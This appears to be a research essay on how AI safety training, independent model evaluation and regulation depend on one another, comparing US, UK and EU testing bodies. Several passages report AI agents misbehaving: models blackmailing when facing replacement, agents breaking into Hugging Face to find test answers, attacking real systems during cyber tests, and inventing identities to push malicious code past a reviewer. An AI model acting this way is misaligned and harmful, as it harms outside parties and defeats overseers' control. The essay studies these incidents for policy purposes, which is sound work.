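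AI safety laws would probably create far fewer jobs than either of these precedents. The GDPR's rule applies to hundreds of thousands of organisations, whereas the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to a small number of developers. Suppose 20 developers each hire 15 people for evaluation and compliance, auditors hire 150 and regulators hire 50. That would be 500 jobs, almost half the estimated size of the field in 2025.

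However, those 500 posts would be created only once, while fellowships produce new graduates every year. If people stayed for five years on average, there would later be about 100 openings a year. A mandate would also require experienced people first, because a regulator can't learn the job from beginners. For the regulator to employ many juniors, the mandate would have to fund supervisors too and let them spend part of their time on training.

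### Whether trained people can build their own institutions

People who can't find a suitable employer can sometimes start an organisation of their own. MATS says that about 10 percent of its alumni who finished before 2025 co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that are still active. Apollo Research is the best-known example. MATS quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The 2025 count of the field listed 19 staff at Apollo, so a few founders can create far more jobs than they would have filled as employees.

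*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field should put more effort into producing founders. Its author, who acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, thinks that researchers get more status, better pay and better access to advisers than founders do, which discourages people from starting organisations. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 programme.

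The replies raised a serious problem with relying on newcomers to found organisations. A founder constantly has to decide which research is worth doing, often without a mentor or clear feedback on mistakes. One experienced researcher therefore recommended spending some time in the field before founding an organisation. If that is right, new organisations draw on the same scarce senior researchers who could have supervised junior ones elsewhere. Another reader fairly asked whether Apollo had anyone highly experienced when it began, but we can't infer from one success how many inexperienced founders fail.

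Founders need institutions too. A nonprofit needs a funder, and an evaluation company needs access to models and someone who wants its results. Another critic warned against starting "the 5th evals company" when existing organisations could do the work. New organisations add the most capacity when they take on a neglected problem, or when a law or a large customer creates steady demand for their work.

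### Whether a job at an AI company counts

AI companies are the other obvious place for trained people to go, but beginners can't count on finding jobs there. The companies have money, computing power and many experienced researchers, and some critics of the founders essay thought they could absorb large numbers of people. However, AIS Hiring Snapshot found nearly the same small share of early-career jobs on Anthropic's public job board, although most of those jobs aren't in safety. Companies also tend to fill jobs that put safety research into their products with engineers they already employ.

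Safety staff make up a small part of these companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The estimate is rough, but it is a good reason not to treat a company's total growth as growth in safety jobs.

Some people who enter AI through safety programmes end up making it more capable. A former recruiter for workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, recalled that the clearest effect this work had on any participant was to lead one to leave an unrelated job and improve OpenAI's models. In a rough count in 2025, about 30 of some 650 former fellows worked at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly responsible for safety, which suggests that this path is unusual but not negligible.

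A safety researcher at a company still belongs to the talent pool, and may do more to make that company's models safe than an outsider could. How much researchers at companies help regulators and independent evaluators depends on what they work on. Fellows at Anthropic found that models from several companies behaved harmfully, including by blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Anyone can use published research like this to design a test. A company engineer who improves a private safety filter also reduces risk, but doesn't help a regulator check whether the filter works.

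Researchers at AI companies can increase the number of safety specialists available elsewhere by mentoring newcomers. MATS's mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its former fellows work at those companies and at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo. A researcher who trains two future evaluators may contribute more to independent testing than one who joins an evaluation group and trains nobody.

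Funders therefore need to know more than the share of alumni "working in AI safety". They also need to know how many of those alumni work for companies, how many work for public bodies and independent evaluators, and how many now supervise someone else.

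## What happened where one lever was built without the others?

Governments have built the three levers in different orders and to different extents. The United States has a small, skilled testing centre with no power over AI developers. Britain has a much larger institute, also without such power. The EU has strong legal powers but few staff to use them. If each lever needs the others, the United States, Britain and the EU should have run into different problems.

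Comparisons like this are rough because countries differ in far more than their AI policies, and those other differences can also affect the results. The cases also affect one another, since British testers examine American models and a decision in Washington can cut off their access. Some results stay secret because a company fixed a flaw quietly or officials withheld the findings. Nobody has measured how much any of these bodies has reduced the risk of a disaster. Outsiders can see only whether a tester got access, whether it could publish and whether anyone acted on its findings. Comparing one country before and after a change is somewhat more reliable, because fewer other things differ.

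### The American centre before 2026

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role stayed more or less the same. It would test models, help develop voluntary standards and act as the industry's main contact in government. Companies worked with it by agreement.

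That was enough for some useful work. In July 2025 the centre looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI listed this among the collaborations that had improved its security. The company has an interest in praising its partnerships, but little reason to invent a successful attack on its own product.

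The centre did this on a small budget. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its staff included Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

### How the centre lost its public role

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. The news site MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, then became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

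The centre also stopped publishing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In May, White House officials told the centre to take down its announcement of new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished an executive order on AI. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments of models, though testing continued inside the government. Some officials objected that the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power.

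At least one finding still came out. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models. The halt evidently either had exceptions or didn't cover work that a partner published.

The change probably came from a change in political support, because the centre's legal status and its grant from Congress were the same in 2026 as the year before. Models had also become more dangerous, which gave security officials a reason to want more control and secrecy. But the speed of the change shows that the centre had little protection. A law requiring it to publish its findings would have made the June order harder to give, though the White House could still have replaced the director.

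### The June export-control decision

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). CAISI belongs to the same department, so this was an obvious occasion to use its tests.

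The centre seems to have had little influence. Transformer reported that it had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and that Fall had been briefed on the model's capabilities. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. But the decision came from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor David Sacks. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre was equally peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

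The episode supports the claim that evaluators need someone with a duty to act on their results. The same department had both the tests and the legal power, but nothing obliged the people making the decision to use the tests. The episode is only moderate evidence because outsiders don't know what the centre found or what officials read. A statute could have required a written assessment before any restriction, but officials could have read the assessment and made the same choice.

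The decision also complicates the claim that regulation needs evaluations. The government blocked two frontier models, and as far as outsiders can tell, it didn't rely much on its own testers. A state can evidently use a broad power without good tests, but using it predictably is much harder. If a company doesn't know which test result would lead to a restriction, it can't design a safer model to avoid one.

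### Closer to the White House

In autumn 2026 President Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the centre took its present name, CAISSI, which includes the new term. He also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times's list of the force's leaders included nobody from CAISSI. It named the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office.

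In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. An official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices.

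Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the news agency that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The hopeful view is worth taking seriously, because the centre's main weakness in June was its distance from decision-makers. Britain's institute benefits from being close to the prime minister.

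The record so far gives the hopeful view little support. A Commerce official cited by CNA said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, in about April. If so, the centre already had two managers in the White House when its reports stopped and when the administration restricted Anthropic's models. Cairncross took part in the discussions about those models, so he may have passed on the centre's findings privately. Even then, the centre's influence would depend on him staying in favour. Researchers outside the government can't use or check tests they never see.

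### The bills to give the centre a legal basis

A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer also attributed the lower sum to a House rule that capped the authorisation at $20 million.

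Kratsios also told Congress that the centre needed more resources, partly to recruit talented people for limited "tours of duty".

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected that under the bill the centre could do "something similar" to its present work, only more of it and somewhat better. Legal status would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the centre, and stability might attract staff. But companies would still be free to ignore its findings. The bill leaves that problem to a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft, would authorise $100 million and put the centre in charge of licensing private auditors. Companies would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

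Money, permanence and authority are therefore three separate things, and H.R. 9363 mainly offers the first two.

### A larger institute without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute can't order a company to submit a model, delay a release or add a safeguard either. It differs from CAISI, the American centre, mainly in size and political support. Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times.

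The two figures differ because they are based on different American budgets. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer added half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre is spending over two years, for a total of about $15 million. A British budget of roughly $85 million would fit both figures, since it is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.5 times $10 million.

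The institute also has more than three times as many staff. On Transformer's figures, it could still spend nearly twice as much per person on salaries, computing power and everything else. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. In a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it promises recruits "direct lines to No. 10". Advertisements are bound to be flattering, but two appointments support the claim. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has served as its interim director.

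### The test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In December 2026 the institute published a result from Zero Energy, its simulation of the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute took five months to build the simulation, with help on the network from SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the network's security design. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

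The institute gave each AI model a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. The model's goal was to take control of the Windows machines in the research department, and it had to prove this by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores. It got no further instructions.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
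|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5 percent of the time (0.78^12). But the gap between the new models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

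The models worked out their own methods, forming hypotheses about the network's defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing the tools they needed. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No human or AI defenders watched the network, and the institute had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. So the result doesn't show that AI can defeat an alert security team. But the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have done more with a bigger budget, better software around them or a human to guide them.

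The institute had unusually good access for this test, since it received versions without the safeguards against cyberattacks that OpenAI builds into the public models. It also has close partners elsewhere in government, and the NCSC published its own advice alongside the result. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also told them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't monitor or update. This advice was newly urgent but not new, as Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

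It is hard to say how much of the response the test caused. AI-assisted attackers had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, so the NCSC had other reasons to issue a warning. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in a speech that AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put it at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. But he spoke the day before the institute published, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). He may have already known the result, or he may have been responding to the attacks.

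Tests can also quickly become too easy. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts at the task, which it estimated would take people 20 hours. The institute then built harder networks and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve one of them, Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. An institute with a large budget can replace tests that have become too easy, but one with a fixed $10 million a year would struggle to afford five months of work on each replacement.

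### Whether money and backing can stand in for a mandate

The British case refutes the strongest version of the claim that testing needs a mandate. Companies have voluntarily given the institute models before release and versions without safeguards, and they have used its findings. Transformer noted that the safety documentation OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic for Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

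Safeguards have also improved while the institute has been testing them. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in December 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still break every system they tested. Companies also had their own reasons to improve safeguards, so the improvement can't all be credited to the institute.

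Neither country's testers have a mandate, so a mandate can't explain why Britain's have had more influence. The obvious explanations are money, staff and political backing, but Britain has more of all three, so comparing the two countries can't separate their effects. The American centre's history gives some evidence that political backing matters a great deal even when funding doesn't fall. The centre found serious flaws in an OpenAI product in 2025 on $10 million a year, then lost its public voice in 2026 with at least as much money. Extra money probably matters more for how many tests a body can run and how difficult they can be.

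Britain's advantages work only while the company and its home government cooperate, as the institute's trouble getting Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 showed. OpenAI had agreed to the test of the Astra models, so that case didn't show what happens when a company won't cooperate. If OpenAI had objected to the results or refused to strengthen a safeguard, the institute could have warned ministers and other agencies, but it could not have kept either model off the market. The NCSC addressed its response to organisations that might be attacked, which are free to ignore it, and placed no new duty on the models' developers.

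Money, staff and political backing can substitute for a mandate when companies want to be tested and the government wants to listen, but they work poorly when a company has a strong reason to refuse. They are also easy to lose. No statute protects the British institute, so a less interested prime minister could sideline it much as the White House sidelined CAISI.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

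Britain built a testing body before giving anyone a duty to obey it, and Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern across much of their sample of twenty jurisdictions. The sample includes Britain and the EU, which are among the cases above, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They split each law, strategy or guideline into provisions and recorded whom each one addressed and whether it was binding. If a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a finding. An AI model helped find and classify much of the material, and the researchers checked every entry against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed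 the findings for each jurisdiction.

The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 provisions (22 percent) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18, together more than half. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions. Britain had 12, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none placed a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

Evaluation had even less legal force. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six were binding. Ninety allowed or required organisations to assess themselves, and most named a kind of test without defining what would count as a pass. The paper's summary describes the EU as the only place that legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations, but its detailed findings add South Korea, where Article 30 of the 2025 Framework Act also covers companies that build models.

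Eleven of the jurisdictions had created an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on what it found. The institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland could measure or advise but not enforce. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, had two specialised AI bodies with enforcement powers but no evaluation institute. One of the two dates only from June 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it works without such an institute.

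Schwab and colleagues conclude that, outside the EU, these bodies lack authority rather than capability, but their data support only the claim about authority. They recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill, so some of the ten institutes may lack capability as well as authority. The study also covers written rules, not what people do in practice. It excludes defence and national security, where some testing probably happens in secret. Because the jurisdictions aren't a random sample, the 22 percent figure can't be generalised to the world.

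Some of the study's interviews suggest that formal powers matter less than the texts imply. A Japanese expert said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", partly because the government is also a large customer. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. These bodies can get results without a specific AI law because they already have leverage over the companies. A safety institute that grants no licences and awards no contracts lacks that leverage, and most of the companies it needs to influence are abroad.

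### The cases side by side

The table compares the EU with the other cases. The last row covers Schwab and colleagues' sample except Britain and the EU's own institutions.

| Jurisdiction | Mandate | Testing capacity | Staff | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No statutory role for the testing centre, though the Commerce Department can use export controls | Skilled but small, with about $15 million in 2026 | Less than a third of the British institute's | Found flaws in an OpenAI product in 2025, stopped publishing in June 2026 and had little apparent say over Anthropic's models |
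| United Kingdom | None, so companies take part voluntarily | Large, with roughly $85 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Tested OpenAI's models without safeguards and informed official security advice, but lacked access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 |
| European Union | Binding duties, with powers to test, restrict and fine | Its own specialists, plus outside contractors and experts | About 145 in the AI Office, 38 of them in its safety unit | Sent formal questions within weeks, but had imposed no penalty by early December 2026 |
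| Eighteen others | 47 binding provisions, 18 of them Brazilian | Nine have an evaluation body, none with enforcement powers | Not measured | Not measured |

The cases most strongly support the idea that evaluators need someone with a duty to act on their results. The American centre had skilled staff and a model to test, but the decision still went ahead largely without it. This duty doesn't have to come from a law on AI. In Britain, a security agency that trusts the testers can act on their work, though this leads to better defences without getting developers to make changes they don't want to make.

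The evidence that evaluators need a legal right of access is weaker. Britain has often gained access without one, and a British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. All the evidence is consistent with evaluators needing skilled people, but Britain has more money as well as more specialists, so these cases can't show how much a few extra specialists would add.

It is not yet clear that regulation needs tests. The US government restricted Anthropic's models with little visible help from its testers, and the EU has so far used its new powers mainly to ask questions. Neither case has yet shown a regulator failing for lack of a good test. The regulator's need for staff is also unproven, since the AI Office has had its powers for only four months.

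None of these governments trained many specialists while neglecting both testing and law, so the cases are least informative about the talent pool. One hint comes from the American centre, which lost two directors and other staff during 2026. Transformer expected a firmer legal basis to help the centre recruit. If that is right, a mandate can help a testing body keep its staff even before the mandate changes how any developer behaves.

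## Can one lever weaken another?

Most of the failures so far came from shortages, such as testers lacking authority or a regulator lacking staff. More testing, law or training would help there, but it can also do damage elsewhere. Politicians may treat testing as a reason to postpone a law, and a badly designed law can make tests less informative. Companies can hire away the people public bodies need. In 2026 some tests also harmed people who had no part in them.

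### Testing as a reason to wait

Lawmakers who think experts already have a risk under control have less reason to fight for a law. Britain fits this account, since it set up a testing institute and then delayed the binding rules its government had promised. But the government could have had other reasons for the delay, such as not wanting to drive companies away.

The record is clearer in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message he also argued that rules must rest on evidence, and mentioned that the US AI Safety Institute was already developing guidance on national-security risks. A year later, after an expert group he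 had convened published its report, he signed SB 53, which doesn't require outside audits. Newsom therefore used a testing body's work as one argument against a stricter law, though he might well have vetoed the bill anyway.

Companies can also rely on a clean result when they release a model. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5 before release, but during a cybersecurity exercise the model attacked real computer systems while reasoning that they were simulated. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic also had records of a similar incident from January 2026, involving an early version of another model, but didn't notice it until August.

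That case documents false reassurance inside a company, but it isn't evidence that a clean result delayed any law. Alarming results can prompt governments to act. The British institute's findings informed the Prime Minister's call for international guardrails, and the EU began questioning companies after they disclosed accidents during tests.

The danger is greatest when the public sees mostly good results. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A law could require companies to publish failures and the main limits of each test. Lawmakers could still choose to wait, but they would know more about the test results they were relying on.

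### Tests that companies learn to pass

Once a law specifies a test, passing it becomes valuable in itself. In the best-known example, US regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and the EU later added road tests to its rules.

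An AI developer wouldn't need to cheat so deliberately. It could train a model on tasks that resemble the legal test until the score improved, without making the model safer in other situations. A model that recognises tests could produce the same result without anyone at the company intending it. This is still mostly conjecture for AI law, because the EU's AI Act sets no passing score. The risk will grow if European standards bodies prescribe exact tests.

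After its accidents, Anthropic added the situations its audits had missed to its pre-release tests and looked for ways to train the underlying faults out of its models. If it trained a model on the same situations, a better score might mean only that the model had learned the test. One possible remedy is a "held-out" evaluation, which is kept out of training. Anthropic used one to measure biased reasoning, and more alignment training reduced the fault there too.

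A regulator could similarly keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. The law would specify the risk and how thorough the tests must be, and leave the exact tasks to the testers. Companies would be less certain how to comply, so they would need a way to challenge a faulty test. Brundage and colleagues add that lawmakers should be able to change the definition of which developers need an audit, since a measure that works well today may not in a year. They also suggest letting regulators with technical skills grant quick exemptions, which again depends on the supply of such people.

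### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

If a law requires audits and lets each company choose and pay its auditor, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, published by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so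 it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. Measuring chimney emissions is also much simpler than judging an AI company.

Brundage and colleagues consider other sources of money, including insurers, funds run by a regulator, industry levies and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They favour studying insurers and regulators as payers but recommend no particular model, because the evidence is limited. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate estimate of the losses it covers, but less reason to care about a catastrophe that its policy excludes, or one large enough to bankrupt it anyway.

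Changing who pays wouldn't make auditors fully independent. Unpaid evaluators still need access to the company's next model, so they may hesitate to publish a harsh finding. This pressure already exists without a legal mandate. Brundage and colleagues point out that mandatory audits and standard terms partly relieve it in other industries. A mandate could therefore make auditors more independent, provided the company can't freely choose, pay or dismiss them.

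Regulation could also create more work than good auditors can handle. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on specialised safety evaluations of frontier AI. If a law suddenly required thorough audits of many more companies, some auditors would probably cut corners. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring audits of the most advanced developers first and adding other companies as the number of auditors grows.

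### Where the specialists go

Evaluation groups are small, so losing a few people matters. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50. If an AI company hired five of them, METR would lose between a tenth and a quarter of its staff, while the company would grow only slightly.

The best figures on where trained people go cover research fellows. In the 2025 count, under 5 percent of former fellows worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The same share of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 would be roughly 90 to 115 people. Some would have joined these companies without a fellowship, and others may bring useful caution to teams that build models. Safety programmes therefore supply some staff who may advance capabilities, but the figures don't measure how much faster AI develops as a result.

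For officials, the evidence comes mainly from individual careers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later worked at the US government's testing centre, was on OpenAI's board by September 2026. It also calls him a US government adviser. Anyone who was a board member and a government adviser at the same time would have a conflict of interest if the government had to decide on an OpenAI model.

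But the blog mentions him because he had publicly warned that OpenAI wasn't on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. A board member can see evidence that outsiders can't, and may be harder for the company to dismiss. People who have worked on both sides also know which documents to request and which explanations to doubt. Governments would lose much of this knowledge if they excluded everyone with a company background. Suspicion of such backgrounds can also lead to a public body losing its leader, as happened when the White House removed a testing director who had worked for Anthropic.

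The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would reduce such conflicts, provided they are short enough not to put off the few willing candidates.

### When a test does the harm

In summer 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests: OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and Britain's AISI on 4 August. The AISI incident happened in late July. The table shows the scale of each case.

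| Tester | Scale | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 17,600 actions, as reconstructed by the victim | Models broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to their test |
| Anthropic | Three incidents in 141,006 runs, and a fourth that it found later | Models gained access to outside organisations' systems, and harmful code ran on 15 outside computers |
| AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | No real-world harm found, because the most serious attempts failed |

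The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to leave a sealed environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a setup error had left the company's test machines connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they were offline. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

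The British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade a human reviewer to accept it, but the reviewer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of its security alert, but acknowledged that it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran.

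Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported another case, in which a Google model entered the systems of three companies during a test. Punto Informatico noted that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent evaluators.

Supporters of testing reply that it exposed dangerous behaviour before that behaviour could cause worse harm. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that finding and sharing such behaviour was exactly what AISI was for. He has a point, since Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to operational failures and only later concluded that its models had reasoned in biased ways and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models.

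But much of that knowledge came from the simulation, which harmed nobody. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the original behaviour. Testers have good reasons to remove safeguards, because criminals may find ways around them, but they don't need to put other people's computers at risk. Better isolation and live monitoring would probably have prevented most of the damage in the Anthropic and AISI cases. They are less certain to work against models that can discover new flaws, as OpenAI's did.

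An accident can also set back other testing. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations when it found the problem, and now sets security requirements for outside partners that want to run unreleased models without safeguards. Both precautions are sensible, but a small evaluator may struggle to afford the required security. The accidents also created more work for METR, which is investigating Anthropic's incidents, helping to assess OpenAI's and discussing a review of AISI's.

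### Whether EU law covers accidents during tests

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's case therefore probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents. He considers the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

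The Commission takes a narrower view of the exemption. Punto Informatico quotes an official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules to the testing phase itself, but that they will apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The German technology site Hardwareluxx points out that the exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A company could answer that it never planned a real-world test. As an alternative, Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

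The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act, since a victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But the Act's wording gives companies a serious defence, and only a court can settle the matter.

A broad exemption lets developers test dangerous abilities without fear of a fine, but it weakens their incentive to contain the tests. A narrow one could discourage them from looking for past accidents, because disclosing what they find might bring a large penalty. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Anthropic found its incidents by voluntarily searching old records, and that both companies told the Commission before going public.

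Lawmakers could avoid much of this conflict by requiring developers to report any test that harms outsiders and reserving the heaviest fines for concealment or repeated carelessness. Küsters recommends clear rules for reporting accidents that happen before release, and compares the problem with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

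### Which effects are documented and which can be avoided

| Negative effect | Strength of the evidence | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians use testing as a reason to wait | Documented as an argument in California, but its effect on the decision is unclear | Publishing failures and the limits of tests |
| A clean test gives false reassurance | Documented at Anthropic | More varied tests and closer reading of the records, though some faults will still escape |
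| Developers train for a legal test | Documented for cars, but conjecture for AI law | Secret tests that change regularly |
| Paid auditors are too lenient | Documented in other industries, but conjecture for frontier AI | Independent assignment, payment and rechecks |
| Companies drain public bodies and evaluators | Individual moves documented, but the overall harm is conjecture | Better public pay and short waiting periods |
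| Tests harm outsiders | Documented in 2026 | Isolation, live monitoring and a duty to report |

Most of these problems call for better tests and laws rather than fewer. Competition for specialists is harder to solve this way, because someone who joins a company can't also work full-time for a regulator. Until there are more experienced people, hiring by one employer will often leave another short of them.

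## Does interdependence make it misleading to rank the levers separately?

If a funder reads that evaluations are a higher priority than training, it may move money from training to evaluations. This could be a mistake if existing evaluators lack staff, or if nobody has to act on their results. The objection to ranking the levers separately is that a list of priorities leaves out such facts.

### Rankings people have made

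*Intervention Portfolio*, an unsigned web guide to ways of reducing AI risk, carries little authority but clearly illustrates the problem with ranking the levers separately. It rates evaluations "high priority" and field building, which includes training new specialists, "medium-high". It also describes field building as multiplying the effect of technical and governance work. If so, the value of training depends on how much of that work already exists, but the guide doesn't specify how much its ratings assume.

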